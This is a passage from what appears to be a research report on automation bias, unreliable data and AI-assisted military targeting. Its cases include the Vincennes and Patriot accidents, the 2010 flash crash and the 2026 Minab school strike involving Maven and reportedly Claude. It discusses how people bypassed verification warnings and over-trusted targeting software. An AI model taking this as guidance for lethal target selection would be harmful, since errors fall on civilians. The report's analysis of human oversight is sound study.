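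The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for fighters, and flew for only seven minutes. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that equipment fell over in the control room. Captain William Rogers learned of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

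The Aegis system showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending out a civilian identification code, but Rogers heard that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards his ship.

The wrong identification began with the equipment used to identify aircraft by radio. An operator sends a query and reads the code that comes back from a chosen area. The operator selected the airliner as it took off, but the area did not move with it. He had to move it by hand, and he left it over the airport for almost 90 seconds. The weather was carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the reply he read probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He reported the airliner as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else questioned the identification.

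In the last half-minute or so, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress unconsciously makes the evidence fit what he already believes. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the petty officer's reports without checking the display in front of him. The large screens the captain relied on could not show live altitude.

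Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but held off because it was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. American ships also sent repeated warnings, but the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian emergency channel, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about which mistake mattered most. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a dive may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correcting either error would have changed the outcome, because the crew would still have assumed that an unidentified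 aircraft approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings was hostile.

A better display could have saved the airliner if Fogarty and Crist were right, but in Crowe's view the rules and the shortage of time were more to blame. The rules had been revised after an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS *Stark* in 1987 and killed 37 sailors, and they stressed that American commanders did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. But the captain of the USS *Sides*, a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had judged the airliner to be no threat, which suggests that the attack could have been avoided despite the rules and the lack of time.

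The ship was so close to an airport that even Aegis's long-range radar could not give the crew more time to check. According to Fogarty's report, American naval weapons often reacted faster than sensors could evaluate a target. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon decided to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, but disciplined nobody.

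The attack did not start a wider war. According to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran accused the United States of shooting the aircraft down recklessly after repeated provocations, and many Iranians believed the attack was deliberate. But Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq later that month. A government that suspects an attack was deliberate may still hold back, especially when exhausted by eight years of war. The case is therefore evidence that accidents can look intentional, but not that they lead to retaliation.

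### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot has to stop ballistic missiles, which may leave only seconds to fire, so its designers automated much of its operation. Its operators could stop it from firing but had little time to check whether it had identified a target correctly.

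On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. The battery's software classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's. The crew had about a minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification system, received no answer and fired, killing both men on board.

British investigators reported in 2004 that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and that the Tornado's identification system had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but their training had focused more on generic threats than on the weapons Iraq had or on spotting false alarms.

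On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 fighter and killed its pilot. According to later accounts, the radars had produced a false track of an incoming ballistic missile. Officers told the battery to make its launchers ready, expecting to decide afterwards whether to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it launched two missiles once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. It also found that the system suited heavy missile attacks, which did not occur. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

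These numbers made false alarms a serious problem even for accurate software. If Patriot had mistaken just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. In a war with 900 enemy missiles, the same error rate would have made less than 1 per cent of its warnings wrong. Whether a setting is sensible therefore depends partly on how many missiles the enemy fires.

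Automation may still have been the right choice overall, despite the losses. The panel judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, and a single ballistic missile that hit a headquarters or barracks could have killed many more than three people. But a crew could have kept automatic fire for ballistic missiles while checking more carefully before shooting at anything that flew like an aircraft.

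### Which causes mattered

The table separates the causes that investigators and historians identified in the three military cases. It leaves out the F/A-18 because the public record of that accident is less detailed.

| Cause | Oko, 1983 | *Vincennes*, 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or software | Software mistook sunlight for launches | No significant fault | Criteria for missiles were too broad |
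| Interface and information | Little public evidence | No live altitude on the large screens, and a listening area that had to be moved by hand | Missing communications equipment |
| Crew expectation | A real attack would be much bigger | An Iranian fighter was attacking | Anything that met the criteria was a missile |
| Rules and orders | Pass the warning on | No need to wait for the enemy to fire | Fire in self-defence if the criteria are met |

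Petrov and the *Vincennes* crew both judged the evidence by how well it fitted the attack they had in mind. Petrov imagined a huge strike, so he rejected a report of five missiles, and this prevented an error. The *Vincennes* crew made an error because they imagined a fighter and rejected an altitude that did not fit. More faith in the data would have helped on the *Vincennes* but done harm in Petrov's bunker, so it is poor advice to tell crews to trust either their instincts or the machine.

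Chatham House draws a similar lesson from a set of cases that includes the 1983 false alarm, warning that people can have too much or too little confidence in nuclear command systems. Crews need to know when a system is likely to be wrong. Petrov knew that Oko was unreliable and could see that the attack it reported made little military sense. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, with an incomplete air picture and no training that would have made them suspicious.

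The *Vincennes* case also weakens the argument that machines are the main danger. The ship's Aegis software measured the altitude correctly, and people replaced the measurement with a false one. This doesn't mean that Aegis should have made the decision by itself. Its makers never claimed that it could identify types of aircraft, and nobody had designed it to weigh the other evidence, such as the late departure or the unanswered warnings. An arrow on the main screen showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than extra autonomy.

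### The flash crash and the fear of a flash war

Each of these accidents involved an automated system on only one side. In *AI and International Stability*, CNAS warns that two opposing sides might both hand control over escalation to machines. It says that minor mistakes could then spiral out of control before people had time to intervene, and that the war would become much harder to end. Some writers call this a "flash war", after the flash crash on American financial markets on 6 May 2010.

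At 2:32 that afternoon, a large fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value depended on the American stock market. The fund used a program set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised trading volume, which led the fund's program to sell faster.

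In one 14-second period, high-speed trading programs exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200, so they provided very little real demand. Prices plunged, and at one point the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points on the day. People could see prices falling but could not work out why in time to stop the fall.

At 2:45 and 28 seconds, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to recover. Many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several more minutes, some at a penny and others at $100,000. That evening, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 of the worst trades.

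American regulators emphasized the fund's selling program in their report, but the Chicago exchange disputed its importance. In 2015 prosecutors also accused a trader in London of contributing to the crash with fake orders. The dispute over what had happened lasted years, even though the market records every trade. Establishing what happened in a battle between two secretive armed forces would be much harder, and both governments would have to decide how to respond before the investigation was finished.

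The crash strongly supports one part of the flash-war argument, that programs which each follow sensible instructions can together produce a result none of their owners wants. Testing each program by itself might not reveal the danger, because it comes from the way the programs interact. A navy can test its own drone boats against each other, but not against a rival's.

The comparison with markets is limited because no authority can make two hostile fleets pause together. An exchange can stop all traders at once, so none of them loses an advantage by stopping. An admiral could program boats to hold fire after two shots until an officer approved more, but might lose the fleet if the enemy's boats kept shooting. The deaths would also be permanent, whereas an exchange can cancel trades later that day.

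But battles have delays that markets do not. A missile that flies at 900 kilometres an hour needs almost seven minutes to travel 100 kilometres. If officers take five minutes to decide on each reply, each exchange takes about 12 minutes. If software decides instantly, it takes about seven, and the two sides can complete four exchanges in half an hour instead of two. This is still much slower than trading in a flash crash, and a head of government could still make a telephone call between missiles. Ammunition also limits the number of exchanges, whereas traders can resell the same contract all day.

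These delays shrink when opposing drones meet at close range, and they almost disappear in cyberattacks and radio jamming. A flash war therefore seems most plausible among forces that are already close together or inside each other's networks. Even there, a clash between machines might end once the machines are destroyed. To become a war, it would have to spread to forces that can do much more damage, and armed forces could most usefully require human approval at that point.

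An incident in the Iraq war is a small military example of interacting warning systems. On 24 March 2003, a day after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The aircraft's equipment warned the pilot that a missile battery was tracking him, and he fired an anti-radar missile that hit the radar. Nobody died. The exchange stopped after one shot, largely because both sides belonged to the same armed forces and a common commander could sort it out. Two rival states would have had no shared headquarters to do this.

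### The limits of old cases

Historians write about false alarms that nearly caused a disaster, and inquiries follow actual disasters. Hardly anyone investigates when a crew sees a strange signal, checks it and goes back to work. Famous cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often automated systems fail, or how often people catch the failure.

A collection of past accidents leaves out much ordinary activity, as a rare set of figures from the United States shows. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that American warning centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about possible missile launches in 1979 and 1980, or four or five a day. Officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be a potential threat to North America. All of these calls followed a real physical signal, so they don't include computer faults such as the failed chip that, according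 to PBS, put random numbers of attacking missiles on American screens.

None of these alarms led to a launch, which is good evidence that officers could handle routine ones. It is weaker evidence about a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and might treat the same signal differently. Very few of the recorded alarms came at such moments. Similarly, most of the 41,000 coalition flights in 2003 were uneventful, but few of them tested Patriot's ability to tell aircraft from missiles, because the rest never came close to meeting its criteria for a missile.

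The sources have weaknesses. Podvig finds almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light. Much of the account of the 1983 false alarm depends on what Petrov said years later. The *Vincennes* inquiry had excellent data, but the American military was investigating itself. The published report did not mention that the ship had been in Iranian waters, which Crowe acknowledged in 1992.

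None of these systems used machine learning. The problems with displays, training, expectations and rules would probably be much the same with newer software, because they concern the people around it, but the faults in the software itself may be different. Engineers could trace Oko's false alarm to sunlight and Patriot's error to written criteria, and they could change both systems. A program that has learned its criteria from millions of examples may have no written rule to correct, and retraining it to fix one mistake can introduce others.

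Machine learning might also have prevented some of these accidents. Software trained on thousands of flights out of Bandar Abbas could have recognised that Flight 655 was climbing like an airliner. But the crew ignored a correct altitude reading that morning, and they might have ignored the software's assessment as well.

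## Unreliable battlefield data and AI-assisted targeting

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data. Targeting software can also identify the wrong target while working as designed, if its data are wrong. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit an Iranian school that a US intelligence database still listed as a military site.

### How data fail

Battlefield data can fail in at least five ways, and each calls for a different check.

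| Fault | Example | A check that might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Cloud hides a bus parked beside a missile launcher | A second sensor, or waiting |
| Stale | A barracks has become a clinic | A recent photograph |
| Mislabelled | An analyst tagged civilian lorries as military ones | A second analyst who has not seen the first label |
| Spoofed | A false satellite-navigation signal misleads a drone about its position | Navigation that does not need the signal |
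| Unlike the training data (distribution shift) | A program trained on intact buildings examines a bombed town | Tests in local conditions |

Better software helps mainly with unfamiliar conditions. It can't detect that a barracks has become a clinic if its only photograph is ten years old. It may even label the building a barracks with high confidence, because the confidence score depends on how closely the photograph resembles the training examples, not on the photograph's age.

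Arthur Holland Michel argued in *Known Unknowns* (2021), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that such failures are inevitable but cannot be predicted individually. A commander can know that smoke and jamming will cause mistakes without knowing which vehicle the software will misidentify. Testing helps, but testers can only include conditions they have thought of.

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay treat AI as an inexpensive way to predict things such as whether an object in a photograph is a tank. A decision also requires data and judgement, for instance about how many civilian deaths would be too many. They expect automation to work well where the data are good and the judgement is simple, as in some office work and logistics. Where the judgement is simple but the data are poor, they call automation premature. They expect enemies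 to corrupt data and make judgement harder, so they think AI makes people more important in war.

### Why nuclear warning systems train on simulated attacks

Software for nuclear warning has to be trained on simulations, because no warning centre has recorded a nuclear missile attack. The centres have recorded many missile tests and space launches, but nearly all involved a single rocket, often from a known site. A large attack could involve hundreds of missiles and decoys, perhaps after a cyberattack had disabled some sensors.

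Engineers who simulate attacks to train detection software must decide what the enemy would fire, in what order, and how each sensor would respond. The software learns these assumptions along with the physics. If it detects 99 per cent of further attacks from the same simulator, the engineers know only how well it handles the kinds of attack they anticipated.

False alarms are easier to measure, because engineers can run the software on real peacetime recordings. But showing that they are rare takes many recordings. If the software processes *n* independent recordings without a false alarm, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it gives fewer than one false alarm per million recordings, they would need about 3 million recordings without one.

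Those recordings would also come mostly from ordinary weeks. In a crisis, when the false-alarm rate matters most, both sides would move forces and might jam each other's sensors, so even a well-measured rate could be a poor guide.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose software examines 10,000 objects, of which 50 are missile launchers. It detects 99 per cent of the launchers and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of everything else. On average, it correctly flags 49.5 launchers and wrongly flags 99.5 other objects. Only about one alert in three is correct, even though both error rates are 1 per cent.

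Detecting every launcher would hardly change the share of alerts that are correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise that share to 83 per cent. Requiring two detectors with the original error rates to agree would raise it to 98 per cent, but only if their errors were independent. They might not be, because an object such as a lorry carrying long pipes might trigger false alarms from both.

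The alerts also become less accurate as a campaign succeeds. Once the attacker has destroyed 40 of the 50 launchers, only about 9 per cent of the original software's alerts are correct, because so few launchers remain. Officers who learned to trust the software in the first week would trust it too much by the fourth. Patriot crews had a similar problem in 2003, when real missiles were rare.

Analysts have to sort the good alerts from the bad. At ten minutes per alert, one analyst would need about 25 hours to check the 149 alerts from the first search. A commander who wanted to strike within five hours would need five analysts or would have to skip most of the checks.

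### Why stale records get through

Buildings can cause a different problem, because they may have been on a target list for years and their records may no longer be accurate. Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 target records, ten of which are out of date. Ten analysts who each need 20 minutes per record can recheck 240 in an eight-hour shift. If they choose records at random, they will miss an average of 7.6 of the ten outdated ones.

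The same team would need just over 33 hours to recheck everything. If planners instead used faster software to expand the list to 2,000 records of the same quality, 20 would be stale. The team, working as carefully as before, would still find only 2.4 of them, and the number left undetected would more than double, to 17.6.

Choosing the right records to check can matter more than checking quickly. If a database marked its oldest records, and eight of the original ten stale ones were among the oldest 240, the team could find all but two by checking those 240. It would lose that advantage if commanders told staff to ignore the marks.

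### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders were using the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes what it can now do:

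1. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data into one picture.
2. It lists possible targets by type and ranks them by importance.
3. It proposes a unit, a weapon and an approach for attacking a target, which an officer can select by clicking on a screen.
4. After a strike, it processes damage reports and produces a new list.

Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, by the White House's count, more than 13,000 in the first 38 days.

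Press accounts disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which became part of Maven in late 2024. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

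Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans would always decide what to shoot, while AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. Officers still had to approve each strike, but proposals could reach them much faster.

*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Pentagon figure of roughly 60 per cent for Maven's rate of correct identification. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers recognised tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. The software may have improved since then. The tank figures also do not measure how often planners attacked the wrong building, because recognising a tank is a different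 task from checking an old record.

The military value of this speed is uncertain. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Speed may therefore have given commanders a much smaller advantage than they believed when they acted.

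### The strike on the Minab school

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Staff had been calling parents to collect their children. One father, whose two sons died, told The Washington Post in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that he was waiting for them at the front door when the first missile struck.

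The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times found from satellite images that a fence had separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016. Other images showed public entrances, a sports field, and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still labelled the building a military target when it sent its data to Centcom.

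*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that at least one American analyst had noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in 2019, in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Analysts looked at the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. The Decoder adds that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late.

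CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the Minab school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as alerts to re-verify the intelligence, built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

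The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation also blamed haste. They told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalise targets. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare target lists, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes.

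Fewer people were available to catch a mistake because Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have revealed the error.

### Whether AI was to blame

Three weeks after the strike, the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people had made the mistake. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer comparison of satellite images,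 or just an internet search, could have revealed the school. Officials gave The New York Times a similar account that month.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for its September report gave AI a larger role. They said some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But the record passed through Maven, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

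These accounts are largely compatible. People attached the wrong label years before the war, as Albergotti reported, but misplaced trust in Maven may help explain why nobody removed it. If so, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because staff relied on a check that the software may never have made.

It is harder to fit this together with CNN's report. Staff who saw warnings about old intelligence had no reason to assume that the software had found nothing wrong. Perhaps the warnings appeared in a database while the planners worked in Maven, or commanders saw them and junior staff did not. Several points about the role of AI remain unconfirmed:

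- whether Maven's ranking led planners to choose the site, or they would have attacked it anyway
- whether Claude or any other language model processed the record
- whether the bypassed warnings included one about this building
- whether Centcom carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence.

Software designed to look for such errors might have caught this one. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. If such a check flagged 90 per cent of stale records and 5 per cent of good ones, then out of 1,000 records with ten stale ones, it would flag about 59, including nine of the ten. A team that could recheck 240 records in a shift could review all the flagged ones, leaving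 one stale record, compared with about eight if it chose 240 records at random.

### The death toll and the investigation

Counts of the dead at Minab differ. *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026) cites Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, who said that 150 students died. In November, *Americans Admit to the Massacre of Minab's Children*, a Persian-language article from Iran's Mehr News Agency, published a breakdown that it attributed to the Republican congressman Thomas Massie: at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. A letter from 25 U.S. senators (2026) relied on press reports.

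| Source of the count | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, June | About 120 | Nearly 200 |
| U.S. Senate letter, July | About 120 | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 168 | 182 |
| Los Angeles Times, September | At least 123 | More than 150 |
| Massie, cited by Mehr News Agency | At least 120 | At least 156 |

The total counts differ less than the counts of children. Some early reports gave a total of about 168, the same number that state media gave for children alone, so somebody may have confused the two. Massie also counted many more adults than state media did. No published list of names has resolved these differences.

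Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to investigate, and the general submitted a report in April. By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. An American official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace that stage. The senators asked for the full report by 20 July and pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

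In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The strike's legality depends largely on how thoroughly the attacker checked the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, so an honest belief in an old database entry may not be enough.

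The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the Pentagon intended to withhold the findings until at least after the elections on 3 November. Officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. Both the House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill would try to force its release. There was no word of publication in the weeks after the elections.

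### Israel's Lavender system

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, Israeli targeting software that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and that a check of several hundred cases had found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. They said officers often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

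The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Lavender's existence and its use by intelligence staff are therefore well established. Its influence on targeting decisions in practice is disputed, and nobody outside the military can verify the 10 per cent figure.

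The officers also described familiar problems with the data. Engineers had used the label "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Phones changed hands, so a record could point to the wrong person. A target might also leave home between the last check and the strike, so the bomb could kill his family or neighbours but not him. The 10 per cent figure would not include such a case, because it measured only whether the software had identified the right sort of person.

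If the officers were right, the checks were short because of a demand for more targets, not a fear that Hamas would shoot first. An armed force can cut the time for human review even when the enemy isn't forcing it to hurry.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming has encouraged drone autonomy more than the need for quick decisions has. A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by watching its video, but jamming often cuts the link as the drone approaches its target. Both sides therefore use software that can finish the attack after the pilot has chosen a target. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person makes that choice.

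Autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, according to a 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. That explains why both armies want it, but the success rate does not measure how often pilots misidentify targets. If a pilot locks on to an ambulance by mistake, better guidance makes a hit more likely.

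Drones can withstand jamming without being autonomous. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video without radio and keeps the pilot in control. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so an army may still prefer autonomous drones for some missions.

Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and select targets on its own. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting can miss camouflaged targets, and he saw a danger in the Minab strike that was already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

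Reports in 2026 said that a Russian drone had killed civilians. Such deaths are difficult to attribute to autonomy, because a UN commission of inquiry found in 2025 that Russian pilots had also deliberately attacked civilians with drones they steered themselves. Investigators would need to know whether the pilot was still connected to the drone, who or what selected the target, and what the drone's camera captured. Wreckage seldom provides all of this information, and Russia has little reason to publish the rest.

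### What field reports can show about speed

Field reports can show how haste removed a particular check. In the Minab case, officials described a shortened timetable, and CNN's sources said commanders bypassed warnings to save time. This is fairly good evidence that speed contributed to the strike, although the sources were anonymous and may have wanted to shift blame. It is weaker evidence about fast AI in general, because the rush began with a political decision about the size of the first attack. No public account connects the strike to Hegseth's January memorandum, which ranked slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

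Bad data can also lead to deadly mistakes without AI. In 1999, the CIA gave the American military the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because its maps were old. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The New York Times notes that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, much as some Centcom staff reportedly assumed Maven would flag stale intelligence. The strike also shows how errors from old maps can draw in a country outside the war, though China did not retaliate with force.

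To measure the effect of speed, researchers would need error rates from fast and slow operations against similar targets. A faster campaign could have a lower error rate and still make more errors. For example, a slower campaign that hits 2 wrong targets in 1,000 strikes has an error rate of 0.2 per cent, while a faster one that hits 20 wrong targets in 13,000 strikes has a rate of about 0.15 per cent.

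No armed force has published such rates for the wars in Iran, Gaza or Ukraine. According to the Miami Herald, Cooper told the Senate that Minab was the only civilian casualty incident he knew of in more than 13,600 American strikes. That would imply an error rate of less than 0.01 per cent, but human rights groups and journalists have found other incidents, and the UN mission examined another American strike that killed 22 people in Lamerd on the same day. The true rate cannot be calculated from press reports either, because they mostly cover the worst cases, as histories of past accidents do.

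The Pentagon may already hold the data for a better test. Its records could show how many first-day targets carried a warning about old intelligence, how many of those staff rechecked, and how many turned out to be wrong. Suppose 400 targets carried warnings, and staff rechecked 100 chosen at random and removed five because the site had changed. Skipping the check on the other 300 would then probably have left about 15 more errors.

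## Experiments and wargames with human participants

Experiments can test on a small scale how a condition such as time pressure affects decisions. Researchers give comparable people the same task, randomly vary one condition and see whether their decisions change. Nobody can do this with a real war, for example by rerunning the first day of the Iran war with a slower timetable and counting the targets chosen by mistake.

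### Watching gauges with a computer's help

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a classic experiment on automation bias, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, following a moving target while watching several gauges for unusual readings. One group also had a computer that monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The researchers explained that the computer was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

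The researchers then made the computer fail. When it gave no alert for an unusual reading, the students using it noticed only 59 per cent of these events, while students without a computer noticed 97 per cent. Psychologists call such misses errors of omission. When the computer recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time, which is an error of commission. The Centcom staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence risked errors of omission, because they may have taken the lack of an alert to mean that a record was sound.

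These error rates cover only the events that the computer got wrong. Suppose that an aid catches 95 of every 100 events and people always respond to its alerts. If they also notice 59 per cent of the other five, they respond to about 98 events, slightly more than the 97 that people notice without help. Automation bias can therefore be severe even when the aid does no harm on average. In a war, that average is a less reliable guide, because the enemy will be looking for events that the aid misses.

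Making the aid more accurate may not solve the problem. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments that found people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. One possible reason is that people who rarely see an aid fail get little practice at catching its failures.

The students had little training and little at stake. They were also doing two things at once, so the experiment mainly tested how people divide their attention, which is a different problem from the one a commander faces when considering a single strike.

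### Advice on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to a military one. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some or all of the identifying features hidden. After most answers, they received advice and could change their answer.

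The researchers randomly varied whether this advice came from an algorithm or a human analyst, and whether that source had finished "extensive testing and training" or was still going through it. The advice could be right or wrong.

People changed 23 per cent of their answers after receiving advice. They had no reason to switch when the advice agreed with them. If half of the advice was wrong, as the design suggests, it contradicted about half of their first answers, so people switched in nearly half of those cases.

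Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, experience with it and general familiarity into one score. They estimated that people with middling scores would switch most often after advice from an algorithm, at 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for those with the lowest scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. For familiarity alone, the estimates were 19 per cent for the least familiar, 29 per cent for those in the middle and 22 per cent for the most familiar.

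Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, those who know a little are overconfident in it, and those who know more understand its limits. If this is right, a short introductory course on AI could make an officer more likely to accept bad advice from an AI system.

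The estimate of 16 per cent for the best-informed people depends on very few participants. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions completely correctly, and the average score was 0.23 out of 1.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, since people who correct a mistake after good advice are using the aid well. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so most had good reason to want help. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased. This rise is better evidence that education helps than the fall in switching.

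Other effects were small. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. In the harder rounds, participants had less time and the aircraft were better hidden. Switching was about 3.5 points higher in these rounds, but they also always came last, so the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from haste.

### Cadets, and people who ignore the machine

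Soldiers might behave differently from the public. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning it matched the quality of the advice more closely.

Kahn and colleagues think that military training and West Point's teaching on AI may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Timing may also explain it, because the public took the test by mid-2023 and the cadets about two years later, when many more people had used chatbots and seen them produce made-up answers. The cadets were also volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and none had yet served as an officer.

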